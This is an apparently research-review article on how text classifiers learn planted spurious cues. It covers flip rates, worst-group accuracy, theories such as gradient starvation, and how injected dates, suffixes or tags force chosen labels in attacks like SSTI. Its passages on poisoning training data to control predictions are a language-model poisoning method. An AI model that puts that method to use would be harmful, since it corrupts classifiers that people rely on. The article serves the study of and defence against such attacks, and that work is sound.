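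A classifier that ignores the cue has a flip rate of zero, but so does one that gives every text the same label. Veitch and colleagues' model did the latter when they penalised dependence on negation words too heavily in a natural language inference task. The flip rate also misses smaller effects, such as a fall in the predicted probability of "positive" from 95% to 55%, so Veitch and colleagues also report the average change in probability.

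The test can also miss a cue with several parts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) plants indicator tokens that determine the label only if another token is in the same text. Swapping the indicators in texts without that token would flip few predictions, even if the classifier had learned the rule perfectly.

Natural cues are harder to edit cleanly than suffixes. *UNMASK* first uses a check that requires no editing, taking examples where a cue is present but its associated label is wrong and comparing how often the classifier predicts that label with how often it does so when the cue is absent. It then has a language model rewrite texts to remove the cue while preserving the true label, and measures reliance as the average fall in the classifier's probability for the associated label. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their true label. Because a rewrite can change other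 things and often removes several cues together, the fall is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

Even so, the method shows that a model doesn't always rely on a correlation in the data. BERT relied on nine of ten cues found in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on a pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pattern multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. The method also found no reliance on any of 13 sentiment-related features in film reviews, but this result is less informative because a rewrite that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive will probably contain some other word of praise. A stable prediction therefore doesn't mean that "wonderful" had no influence.

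Explanation methods estimate a word's influence without editing the text by hand. One such method, SHAP, divides credit for a prediction among the input's words. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 100 Yelp reviews with planted cues. The cue words pushed predictions towards five stars and away from one star, and the effect shrank as the training correlation weakened. These estimates can show which words a classifier relies on, but not how many of its decisions would change without the cues.

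### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers often divide a test set into groups by label and cue and report the lowest accuracy among them, called worst-group accuracy. Two labels and two suffixes give four groups, two aligned and two conflicting. The fine-tuned BERT's 44% accuracy on conflicting reviews is an average over two equally sized groups, so its worst-group accuracy is at most 44%.

Worst-group accuracy reveals a failure that affects only one label, which average accuracy can hide. A low score doesn't identify the cause, however. *Out of Spuriousity* treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance on a spurious correlation, but a group can also score badly because its examples are hard.

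Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, try to separate these explanations by training the same model twice. One version has ordinary training. The other gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which penalises use of the cue. They then compare how probable each version considers the true labels in the worst group:

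K = log [P(labels | texts, reweighted model) / P(labels | texts, ordinary model)]

A high K means that the spurious correlation made the task harder. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, K was 1.00. For MultiNLI it was −0.15, even though the ordinary model's accuracy varied considerably between groups (standard deviation 10.8 points). The low accuracy in some MultiNLI groups may therefore have little to do with the labelled cue. Or reweighting may have failed to stop the model from using the cue, since K is only as informative as the reweighted model is robust. A researcher who injects the cue can avoid this ambiguity by scoring the same difficult text with each suffix.

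Small groups also make measurements unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found erratic results for several protective methods and attributed them mainly to validation sets with two examples per minority group. With two examples, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between models on that basis is close to guesswork. Taking the minimum over many small groups also tends to make a classifier look worse than it is, because chance errors in a single group can determine the score.

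### Forcing a label

An attacker probably cares less about average accuracy than about whether adding the cue produces a chosen label. The forced-label rate measures this as the share of test texts, drawn from every class, that get the label associated with the cue after it is added.

Mateos Salles and colleagues trained one model with a date in every negative film review and another with a date in every positive one. They then put a date in all 25,000 test reviews. The first model labelled 98.7% of them negative (24,686), and the second labelled 98.0% positive (24,488). A base model's predictions were 56% negative and 44% positive.

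Half of the test reviews are negative, so the 98.7% includes many that the model would have labeled negative without the date. A better denominator is the 12,500 positive reviews. Only 314 reviews in total were not labeled negative, so the model must have labeled at least 12,186 of the positive ones negative, or 97.5%. The corresponding figure for the other model is at least 95.9%. A complete test would also run each model on the same reviews without the date, because a model that always answers "negative" has a forced-label rate of 100% without any cue.

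The choice of denominator can change a result by a factor of two. In a separate experiment, Mateos Salles and colleagues define manipulation success as the share of test texts whose prediction the cue moves away from the true label, and report 50.1% for an undefended model. That figure would mean almost complete control if every text in a balanced set received the cue for the same label, since half of the texts would already have that label. If each text instead received the cue for the wrong label, the attack failed about half of the time.

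### The ceiling on the SSTI gap

For most of their experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues use a different measure, the gap between balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) with the cue and without it. They add the cue to the test set as they did in training, to a share s of the texts in one class and to no others, so it never points to a wrong label. The gap therefore measures how much the cue helps when it matches the label. It may be small even for a model that could easily be misled by a date in a text from another class.

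The gap also has a ceiling. Suppose there are K classes (K now being a number, not the statistic of Bell and colleagues) and the model's recall on the chosen class is r without the cue. Adding the cue to a random share s of that class can at best make all of those texts correct. The class's recall then rises from r to (1 − s)r + s, an increase of s(1 − r). The other classes are unchanged, and balanced accuracy averages over all K, so

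gap ≤ s(1 − r)/K

In the main comparison of models, s is 50% and the added dates equal 10% of each affected text's length. The ceiling is highest when r is zero.

| Dataset | Classes | Ceiling if r = 0 (points) | Largest reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 25.0 | 20.14 |
| Financial texts | 3 | 16.7 | 7.50 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) | 5 | 10.0 | 10.04 |
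| Bias in Bios (biographies) | 28 | 1.8 | 1.06 |

A gap of one point would thus be small for film reviews but more than half of the possible maximum for biographies. For CommonsenseQA, 14 of the 24 reported gaps are above 9 points, and three are exactly 10.04. The excess over 10 is consistent with rounding. The test set has about 1,220 questions, so each class has about 245. Half of 245, rounded up, is 123, and dividing 123 by 245 and then by 5 gives 10.04%.

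A gap at the ceiling implies that the model answered every question in the cued class correctly with the date and none correctly without it. The one-sided design explains the failures without the date. If the five classes are equally common, the cued class accounts for only one in nine of the training questions without a date, and each of the others for two in nine. When there is no date, a model that can't answer the questions will therefore be right more often if it guesses one of the other classes.

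The ceiling is lower for stronger models because they make fewer errors for the cue to correct. With LoRA at rank 64, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a gap of 2.98 points on CommonsenseQA. If its clean recall on the cued class was 70%, the ceiling was 3 points and the model followed the date almost every time. On film reviews, its gap was 0.85 points, which would be the ceiling if its clean recall was 96.6%. The smallest model tested, with 22 million parameters, had a gap of 6.97 points, which would be the ceiling if its clean recall was 72.1%. The two models may have followed the date equally often and differed only in how well they judged reviews without it.

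Mateos Salles and colleagues give only gaps in their tables of results, not recall on clean text. They plot balanced accuracy on clean text for the smallest model on film reviews, but that doesn't give the recall for the cued class. Their comparisons between models therefore can't show whether a small gap means that a model resisted the cue or that its clean recall was already too high to rise much. Large gaps are easier to interpret because they limit how high clean recall could have been. A model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points on film reviews, so its recall on positive reviews without dates can't have been above 51%.

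Where clean recall is available, dividing the gap by its ceiling gives the share of the model's errors in the cued class that the cue corrects. This share allows a fairer comparison, but it is unstable when there are few errors to correct. A gap of exactly zero is ambiguous, because a model that gives every text the same label also has a gap of zero. The smallest model had a zero gap on financial texts and biographies at rank 1.

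### Control runs

None of these measures shows how well the classifier would have done if the cue had been uninformative. To find out, a researcher needs to train a second classifier on the same texts, with the same amount of cue material assigned at random. Clark and colleagues included such a run in their inference experiment, so they could tell how much the planted correlation had raised or lowered the score.

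Yu and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on random suffixes. Their fine-tuned BERT scored 70.77 on Amazon reviews at a strength of 50%, where the suffixes carry no information. If a model trained on random suffixes scored 90 on the same reviews, the training correlation would have lowered BERT's score by about 19 points. If it scored 75, the correlation would have lowered the score by only about 4 points, and most of the errors would have other causes, such as short training or the damage the suffixes do to ordinary words.

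Other runs rule out other explanations:

- Train a classifier on unedited text and test it with the cue. This shows whether the cue already meant something to the pretrained model, as a company's or an actor's name might. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a model trained on data with planted cues scored 100% on a synthetic test set, while a similar model trained only on the original data scored at chance.
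- Test the attacked classifier on unedited text and report the recall for each label, which makes it possible to calculate the ceiling on any gap.
- Score every test text with an aligned cue, a conflicting cue and no cue. Adding a version with an unfamiliar suffix, such as "zzzz", shows how much any strange string disrupts the prediction.
- Repeat the training with different random seeds. Yu and colleagues used five, and this may be too few for comparing methods. In their platform-name experiment, two training methods differed by almost five points at a strength of 50%, but a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.060, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

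## Why do classifiers learn the cue when the text is enough?

Most reviews make their sentiment clear, so a classifier could ignore a planted suffix and still label them well. But some reviews are ambiguous, and the cue helps to classify them on the training distribution, so the best policy there is to use it. Training can also produce a classifier that relies on the cue more than the best policy would, even when the text fully determines the label.

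### What the cue is worth

Suppose the two labels are equally common and the cue is unrelated to the text once the label is fixed, as a random suffix is. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a review with text t and cue z is positive:

P(+ | t, z) / P(− | t, z) = [P(t | +) / P(t | −)] × [P(z | +) / P(z | −)]

The first factor is the evidence from the text and the second is the evidence from the cue. At a cue strength of p, the second factor is p/(1 − p) if the cue points to "positive" and (1 − p)/p if it points to "negative". In logarithms, the evidence adds up:

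total log-odds = log-odds from the text ± ln(p/(1 − p))

A cue with a strength of 90% provides evidence at odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 in log-odds. At 70% the odds are about 2.3 to 1, and at 50% the cue provides no evidence. In an ideal learner with exact estimates of these probabilities, a 90% cue would override the text only where the text's evidence is weaker than 9 to 1.

Given its text alone, a lukewarm review ("does the job, though smaller than I expected") might have 3 to 1 odds of being positive, while a rave might have odds of 99 to 1. The table shows the probability of "positive" that an ideal learner would assign to each.

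| Review | Text alone | With the positive suffix | With the negative suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm (3 to 1) | 75% | 96.4% | 25% |
| Rave (99 to 1) | 99% | 99.9% | 91.7% |

The negative suffix changes the classifier's prediction for the lukewarm review but not for the rave. The new prediction is wrong for this lukewarm review, but it is still the best guess on the training distribution, where three quarters of reviews with that kind of text and that suffix are negative. If the cue strength falls to 10%, a classifier that keeps predicting this way gets only 10% of such lukewarm reviews right, while one that used the text alone would still get 75% right.

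By this reasoning, an ideal learner's error rate on conflicting reviews is at most about ten times that of a reader who sees only the text. Where the text's evidence is stronger than 9 to 1, the learner follows the text and makes the same errors as that reader. Where it is weaker, the learner follows the cue and gets every conflicting review wrong, but the reader also gets more than 10% of those reviews wrong.

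Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT got about 56% of the conflicting Amazon reviews wrong. That is within the limit if the model's error rate from text alone is at least 5.6%, which is quite possible with so few training reviews. If its text-only error rate were 3%, the limit would be 30%, and BERT would be relying on the suffix far too much. Without a control run on random suffixes, we can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

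The result from Mateos Salles and colleagues is easier to explain because their dates appeared in only one class. At a strength of 100%, the cue's odds are infinite, so an ideal learner would follow the date regardless of the rest of the text. Their model came close to this, labelling nearly every dated film review negative.

The cue becomes less useful as the text becomes more informative. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) illustrates this with one genuine feature and one spurious feature, both noisy. The best classifier uses both, but as the noise in the genuine feature shrinks to zero, it stops using the spurious one. An ideal learner would therefore ignore the cue in any task where the text alone determines the label, but trained networks often still use it.

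### Simple features first

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A feature whose high values mean one label and low values the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the labels in seven bands needs six.

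Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex, seven-band features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values between examples, accuracy fell to chance, while shuffling all the complex features made no difference. The same network designs reached 100% once the simple feature was removed, so they had the capacity to do better.

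A suffix is likely to be a simple feature because a classifier can detect it from a single token, whereas sentiment depends on negation, contrast and what the reviewer expected. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a classifier could follow the suffix almost perfectly using only averages of BERT's lowest layer.

But the evidence for simplicity bias comes mostly from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and they define one rigorously only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas in a pretrained language model, simplicity depends on what the model already computes. If its upper layers represent praise and complaint clearly, sentiment may be nearly as simple to use as a suffix, and the bias toward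 the suffix should be weaker.

Simplicity bias explains what a network learns early, but further training could still correct the mistake. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* and ask why the more predictive feature does not take over later.

### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, may explain why classifiers learn the cue even when the text is enough. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Training uses the gradient to change the classifier in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each example's effect on the classifier's output is scaled by 1 minus the probability of its true label, so an example that the classifier already labels correctly and with confidence changes it little.

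In the suffix benchmark, each label has 4,500 aligned and 500 conflicting reviews. At the start, the classifier gives every review a probability of 50%, so each review pushes it towards useful text features with a force of 0.5, for a total of 2,500. Suppose the classifier then learns only the cue, at its fair value of 9 to 1. Each aligned review now pushes with a force of 0.1 and each conflicting review with a force of 0.9, so each group contributes a total of 450.

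The two groups' gradients cancel out on the cue's own weight. On the text features they add up to 900, which is 36% of the original gradient, so the classifier keeps learning from the text, but more slowly. If the cue were never wrong, there would be no conflicting reviews, and the gradient would shrink towards zero as the classifier grew more confident. Gradient starvation should therefore be much worse with a perfectly predictive date than with a suffix that matches the label 90% of the time.

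The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, make it precise. They break a network's behaviour into separate feature directions, each with a strength s, and let z* be the trained network's response to a feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

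dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that strengthening feature 1 reduces the final response to feature 2 when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the examples mix them slightly.

The proof assumes two labels, two features, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. The last assumption may fit fine-tuning better than training from scratch, since fine-tuning usually starts close to a good solution. However, Pezeshki and colleagues tested images and artificial data, not language models. In their simplest test, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clusters of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network ignored the vertical axis, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points.

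Their best-known experiment is weaker evidence for starvation. It uses coloured images of handwritten digits, with 25% of the labels corrupted, so a digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, or 85% overall. An ideal learner would therefore follow the colour every time and score 10% on the test set, where the colour matches only 10% of the labels. The ordinarily trained network scored 23.7%. It relied on the colour less than the training data justified, so its failure can be explained without starvation.

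### Margins and skewed data

Nagarajan and colleagues study tasks designed to rule out the easy explanations. The genuine features fully determine the label, and the spurious feature takes only two values and is independent of the genuine features given the label. An injected suffix fits these conditions well, except that real text can be ambiguous. Nagarajan and colleagues also assume a linear classifier that receives the cue as a separate input.

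Their argument depends on margins. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the classifier's score for an example. The margin is y·f(x), which is positive if the classifier is right and larger if it is more confident. Once a linear classifier can label all the training examples correctly, continued training with cross-entropy turns it towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. ("Smallest" refers to the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.)

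If a single genuine feature always equals the label, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, so this preference for small weights does not by itself favour a shortcut. But in real data, some examples are harder to separate than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate images by their genuine features grow with the number of training images, probably because a larger sample contains more hard examples.

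There are then two ways to fit the training data. The classifier can use genuine features for everything, at a cost of ‖w_all‖, the norm needed to separate all the examples. Or it can use the cue for the aligned majority and genuine features to rescue the conflicting minority, at a cost of roughly ‖w_min‖ plus a little for the cue. A small minority is easy to separate, so the second way is cheaper. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in cost a geometric skew. If r is the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and the cue takes the values +1 and −1, the cue's weight w satisfies

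1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the cue on an aligned example lowers its margin by 2w. An example with a margin of exactly 1 then gets the wrong label if w is above 0.5, and the lower bound guarantees that w is this large only when r is below 1/16. With a less extreme skew, the theorem is consistent with heavy reliance on the cue but doesn't prove it.

Even where the max-margin classifier would ignore the cue, training may stop long before the model converges to that classifier. At the start, all examples influence the gradient about equally, so the first steps change the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, or 0.8 for a 90% cue. Later steps should reverse this change, but by then the model classifies nearly all the examples correctly and the gradients are small. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's contribution, relative to that of the genuine features, shrinks only in proportion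 to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, halving the relative contribution the cue has at step 1,000 could take until step 1,000,000. Their upper bound also contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the same quantity that measures the cue's value to an ideal learner.

To isolate this effect, which they call a statistical skew, they started with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images and copied the aligned ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. The copies add no new points to separate, so the geometry stays the same. The networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the cue. This account probably applies to fine-tuned language models, which usually train for only a few passes through the data.

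Puli and colleagues show that a classifier can still rely mainly on the shortcut even after very long training. Their artificial data have 300 features: one that always equals the label, a cue that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and 298 that are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly, with a training loss of around one billionth. On test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored under 40% overall, with about 90% on aligned examples and 30% on conflicting ones.

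A large cue needs only a small weight, so relying on it adds little to the norm of the classifier's weights. The classifier can then use the noise to fit the examples that conflict with the cue. Each example has its own random pattern of 298 numbers, and the classifier can add a multiple of a conflicting example's pattern to its weights. The pattern's dot product with itself is about 298, while its dot product with any other example's pattern is typically about 17 in either direction, so the addition corrects the conflicting example and barely disturbs the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough cue, few enough conflicting examples and enough noise features, a classifier that combines the cue and the noise in this way has a smaller norm than any classifier that relies more on the perfect feature than on the cue.

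They argue that their account explains why classifiers learn the cue in this setting and that three others do not. The cue and the perfect feature are both linear, so simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense can't distinguish them. The data also violate an assumption in the proof by Pezeshki and colleagues. They argue against Nagarajan and colleagues that a positive weight on the cue need not cause any errors, and give an example in which test accuracy stays at 100%.

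The criticisms are fair for this dataset, but the account also relies on strong assumptions. Sentiment labels are often debatable, so no feature of the text predicts them perfectly, and Puli and colleagues do not measure whether a cue in a language model is "large" in the sense the account requires. In their tests on CivilComments, a text dataset, four training losses that keep the margins of different examples similar raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. This suggests that pursuing large margins contributes to the problem, though they ran each method only twice.

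### Memorising the exceptions

A network can fit training examples that conflict with the cue and still rely on it. It learns the cue as a general rule and memorises each exception by some accidental detail, such as an unusual combination of words. Once it labels the exceptions correctly, they no longer reduce its reliance on the cue. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but the network mislabels new conflicting examples because they lack the memorised details.

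*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that large networks tend to learn whichever solution requires the least memorisation. In the suffix benchmark, a classifier that uses only the suffix has to memorise the 1,000 conflicting training reviews. One that uses only the text has to memorise the reviews it would otherwise misread, which number 1,500 of the 10,000 if its error rate is 15% and 500 if it is 5%. On this reasoning, a network relies on the cue when the text is less reliable, although a real network can combine the two.

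Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. They gave the rare groups extra weight during training. The smallest network could not fit all the training data, and its test error on the worst group was 25.6%. Much wider networks fitted all the training data and had worst-group test errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. In simulations with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, large networks no longer had this disadvantage.

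Puli and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the squared norm of a cue-based solution grows with the number of conflicting examples, while the squared norm of a solution based on the noisy genuine feature grows with the size of the whole training set. The theorem applies only if at least 99.95% of the examples are aligned, which is far more than in a dataset with a 90% cue. Their linear classifier also shows that a model can learn the shortcut without having more parameters than examples, so model size is better seen as aggravating the problem than as causing it.

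BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, easily enough to memorise 1,000 reviews. Its pretraining partly determines whether it memorises them or learns something general.

### What pretraining changes

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models learn more from exceptions to a spurious correlation than models without pretraining do. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI, where a premise usually entails a hypothesis that shares most of its words with it, and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which this rule often fails. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance, while the pretrained version scored 62.5% and the largest RoBERTa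 scored 77.1%.

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to exceptions in the training data. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 examples, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. When the researchers removed the non-entailed examples with the most word overlap, up to 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause such a drop. Pretraining had helped the models generalise from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples in the training data.

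A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for recognising paraphrases, has 247 pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings. On a harder test made of such pairs, pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, and an untrained BERT scored 40.6%. Models also learned slowly when fine-tuned on examples from this test, whereas they learned HANS almost at once.

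Longer fine-tuning helped too. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the exceptions in the training set took more than 15 passes to approach zero. This slow correction is what we would expect from a statistical skew. Accuracy on new exceptions also improved, so BERT can't have been merely memorising the old ones. A researcher who stops training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off may miss this benefit.

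Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining. They trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to classify sentences, using examples that fitted two rules equally well: a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Finally, they tested each model on sentences where the rules gave different labels, which showed which rule it had learned.

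When no training example contradicted the superficial rule, the public RoBERTa often followed it and all the other models mostly did. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that contradicted it. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when no superficial feature also predicted the label, so more pretraining mainly affected which features they used.

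The kind of cue made a large difference. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted the label perfectly, but the models strongly favoured a cue based on capital letters. A suffix such as "thexxxx" changes the spelling of a common word, so it may be closer to the capital letters than to the plain word. Warstadt and colleagues used short sentences built from templates, and the grammar always determined the label. A suffix that matches the label 90% of the time has far more counterexamples than they needed, but it competes with sentiment, which predicts the label less reliably than the grammar did.

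Fine-tuning can also undo some of what pretraining provides. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* reports fine-tuning RoBERTa on Amazon reviews in which every review containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representation included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". When a reference classifier trained on unbiased data rated the old and new neighbours, its predicted probability changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points between them. The change was only 0.09 points when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on unbiased reviews. The biased model's final layer therefore receives a representation of "movie" much like that of a real term of criticism.

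### Evidence from current models

RoBERTa is small by 2026 standards, but more pretraining has not removed the problem. A 24-billion-parameter model that Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned with dates still did badly on positive film reviews without a date. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation*, tested eight recent large language models on natural language inference without any fine-tuning. They deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance survived. Models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

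To rule out earlier exposure to MultiNLI as the explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 368 new items based mostly on recent Wikipedia text. All eight models kept more of their performance on items written in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its known cues. When the researchers deleted function words, which include many of those cues, the advantage reversed. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the only model to keep about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), but they tested it on only 400 items per task.

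Deleting the nouns also weakens the evidence from the text, and an ideal learner would rely on a cue when that evidence is weak. The experiment therefore shows that current models have learned the cues and can use them, but not that the models give the cues too much weight when the sentence is intact.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, suggest why pretraining might sometimes increase reliance on a spurious cue. They study text-generating models fine-tuned with LoRA, and argue that an unwanted pattern produces large gradients because the pretrained model assigns it a low probability. If a model can already write code, for example, a malicious tone in every training answer changes its weights more than the code does. This is an assumption of their theory, supported by experiments in which fine-tuning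 on insecure code or bad medical advice altered a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. It doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because their newly added output layer starts with no learned association between the label and either the sentiment or the suffix.

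## What makes an attack stronger or weaker?

A cue can do more damage if it is better evidence about the label or if the classifier learns it more easily. The cue's strength and prevalence affect how good the evidence is. Repeating the cue within a text can make the attack much stronger without changing the evidence. How the model is trained also affects the attack's strength.

Most published tests of these factors use SSTI, which adds dates, country names or HTML tags to texts of one class. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) extends the original SSTI experiments and tries to explain their most surprising result, which involves LoRA.

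### One token per text

SSTI models trained with one date per affected text, the smallest possible dose, gave nearly all of the 25,000 dated film reviews the chosen label. But in training, every text of one class had a date and no text of the other class did, so a classifier could get every training example right by checking only for a date. The experiment shows that a classifier can find one informative token among hundreds of words, but not that one token would control the predictions if the cue were less reliable or less common.

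Yu and colleagues, by contrast, remark that pretrained models withstand many perturbations and that injecting a cue into the text can take considerable effort. Cue strength probably explains much of the difference. The suffix they used indicates the wrong label in 10% of the training reviews, so the classifier still needs the review itself.

### Prevalence

In the SSTI design, raising the prevalence makes a missing date stronger evidence against the cued class. If a share s of the positive reviews in a balanced dataset have a date and none of the negative ones do, positives make up (1 − s)/(2 − s) of the reviews without a date.

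| Positive reviews with a date | Share of positives among reviews without a date | Odds that a review without a date is negative | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.9% | 1.3 to 1 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 2 to 1 | 25.0 |
| 75% | 20.0% | 4 to 1 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 0% | certain | 50.0 |

The last column shows the largest possible gap between balanced accuracy with the cue and without it. This maximum rises with prevalence because the test set has the same share of dated reviews as the training set. Using one date per text, Mateos Salles found the clearest effects when at least half of the cued class had a date, but some of the increase in effect comes from how the gap is measured.

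An attack can be much weaker when a quarter of the class lacks the injected feature. Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort pictures into ten classes, and added a patch to some pictures of one class. With rank-1 LoRA, the gap was 10.0 points when all of that class had the patch, but 0.3 points when 75% did. Ten points is the maximum, which a classifier can reach only if it recognises none of that class's pictures without the patch. When a quarter of the class had no patch, the classifier had to learn what the pictures showed.

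The lowest nonzero prevalence in the text experiments was 25% of one class, or 3,125 texts for the film reviews, so we can't tell from these results how few texts an attacker would need.

### Dose

The number of times a suffix appears in a review affects real classifiers, though it wouldn't affect an ideal learner. If the suffix matches the label 90% of the time, it provides odds of 9 to 1 whether it appears once or 20 times.

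Yu and colleagues doubled and tripled the dose by replacing "thexxxx" with two or three copies of it. They show these results only as box plots, in which their own method, causal fine-tuning, outperforms standard fine-tuning at each dose. They give numerical scores at four and eight times the original dose, but only for causal fine-tuning and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages a model's weights from several points in training. The last column of the table gives the approximate accuracy on conflicting reviews, inferred from the two scores.

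| Method | Dose | Score at 90% | Score at 10% | Implied accuracy, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal fine-tuning | original | 92.37 | 56.40 | 51.9 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 4 times | 89.62 | 42.42 | 36.5 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 8 times | 89.95 | 33.11 | 26.0 |
| SWA | original | 92.19 | 59.75 | 55.7 |
| SWA | 4 times | 89.52 | 41.15 | 35.1 |
| SWA | 8 times | 89.62 | 33.05 | 26.0 |

For both methods, increasing the dose eightfold roughly halves accuracy on conflicting reviews. Scores at a cue strength of 90% hardly change and settle near 90, the score that a classifier using only the suffix would get.

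Puli and colleagues' account of large cues may explain this. More copies have a larger effect on the model's internal representation of the review, so the classifier can use them with only a small weight. The extra strings also break up the sentences, which could make the sentiment harder to detect and the suffix relatively more useful. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the published scores without a control run.

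### LoRA rank

LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrices unchanged and learns a correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank r is the width they share. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 2,000 at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64.

The effect of rank depended on how many dates were added to each text. Mateos Salles first trained the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, on film reviews, adding a single date to half of the reviews in one class. As the rank rose, accuracy on clean reviews stayed about the same while accuracy on the test set with dates went up, so the gap between them widened. When the dates equaled 10% of each affected review's length, the gap narrowed from 20.14 points at rank 1 to 8.26 at rank 16 and 6.97 at rank 64.

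The results were less clear for a model with 335 million parameters. The table shows its gaps on film reviews, again with the cue in half the reviews in one class.

| Cue | Dose | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | one token | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country | one token | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| HTML tag | one token | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Date | 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
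| Country | 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tag | 10% of length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

Country names and HTML tags show the reversal, but a single date does not, because its gap shrinks as the rank rises. For dates, the dose makes little difference to the gap at rank 64 (3.62 against 3.95 points) but nearly triples it at rank 1.

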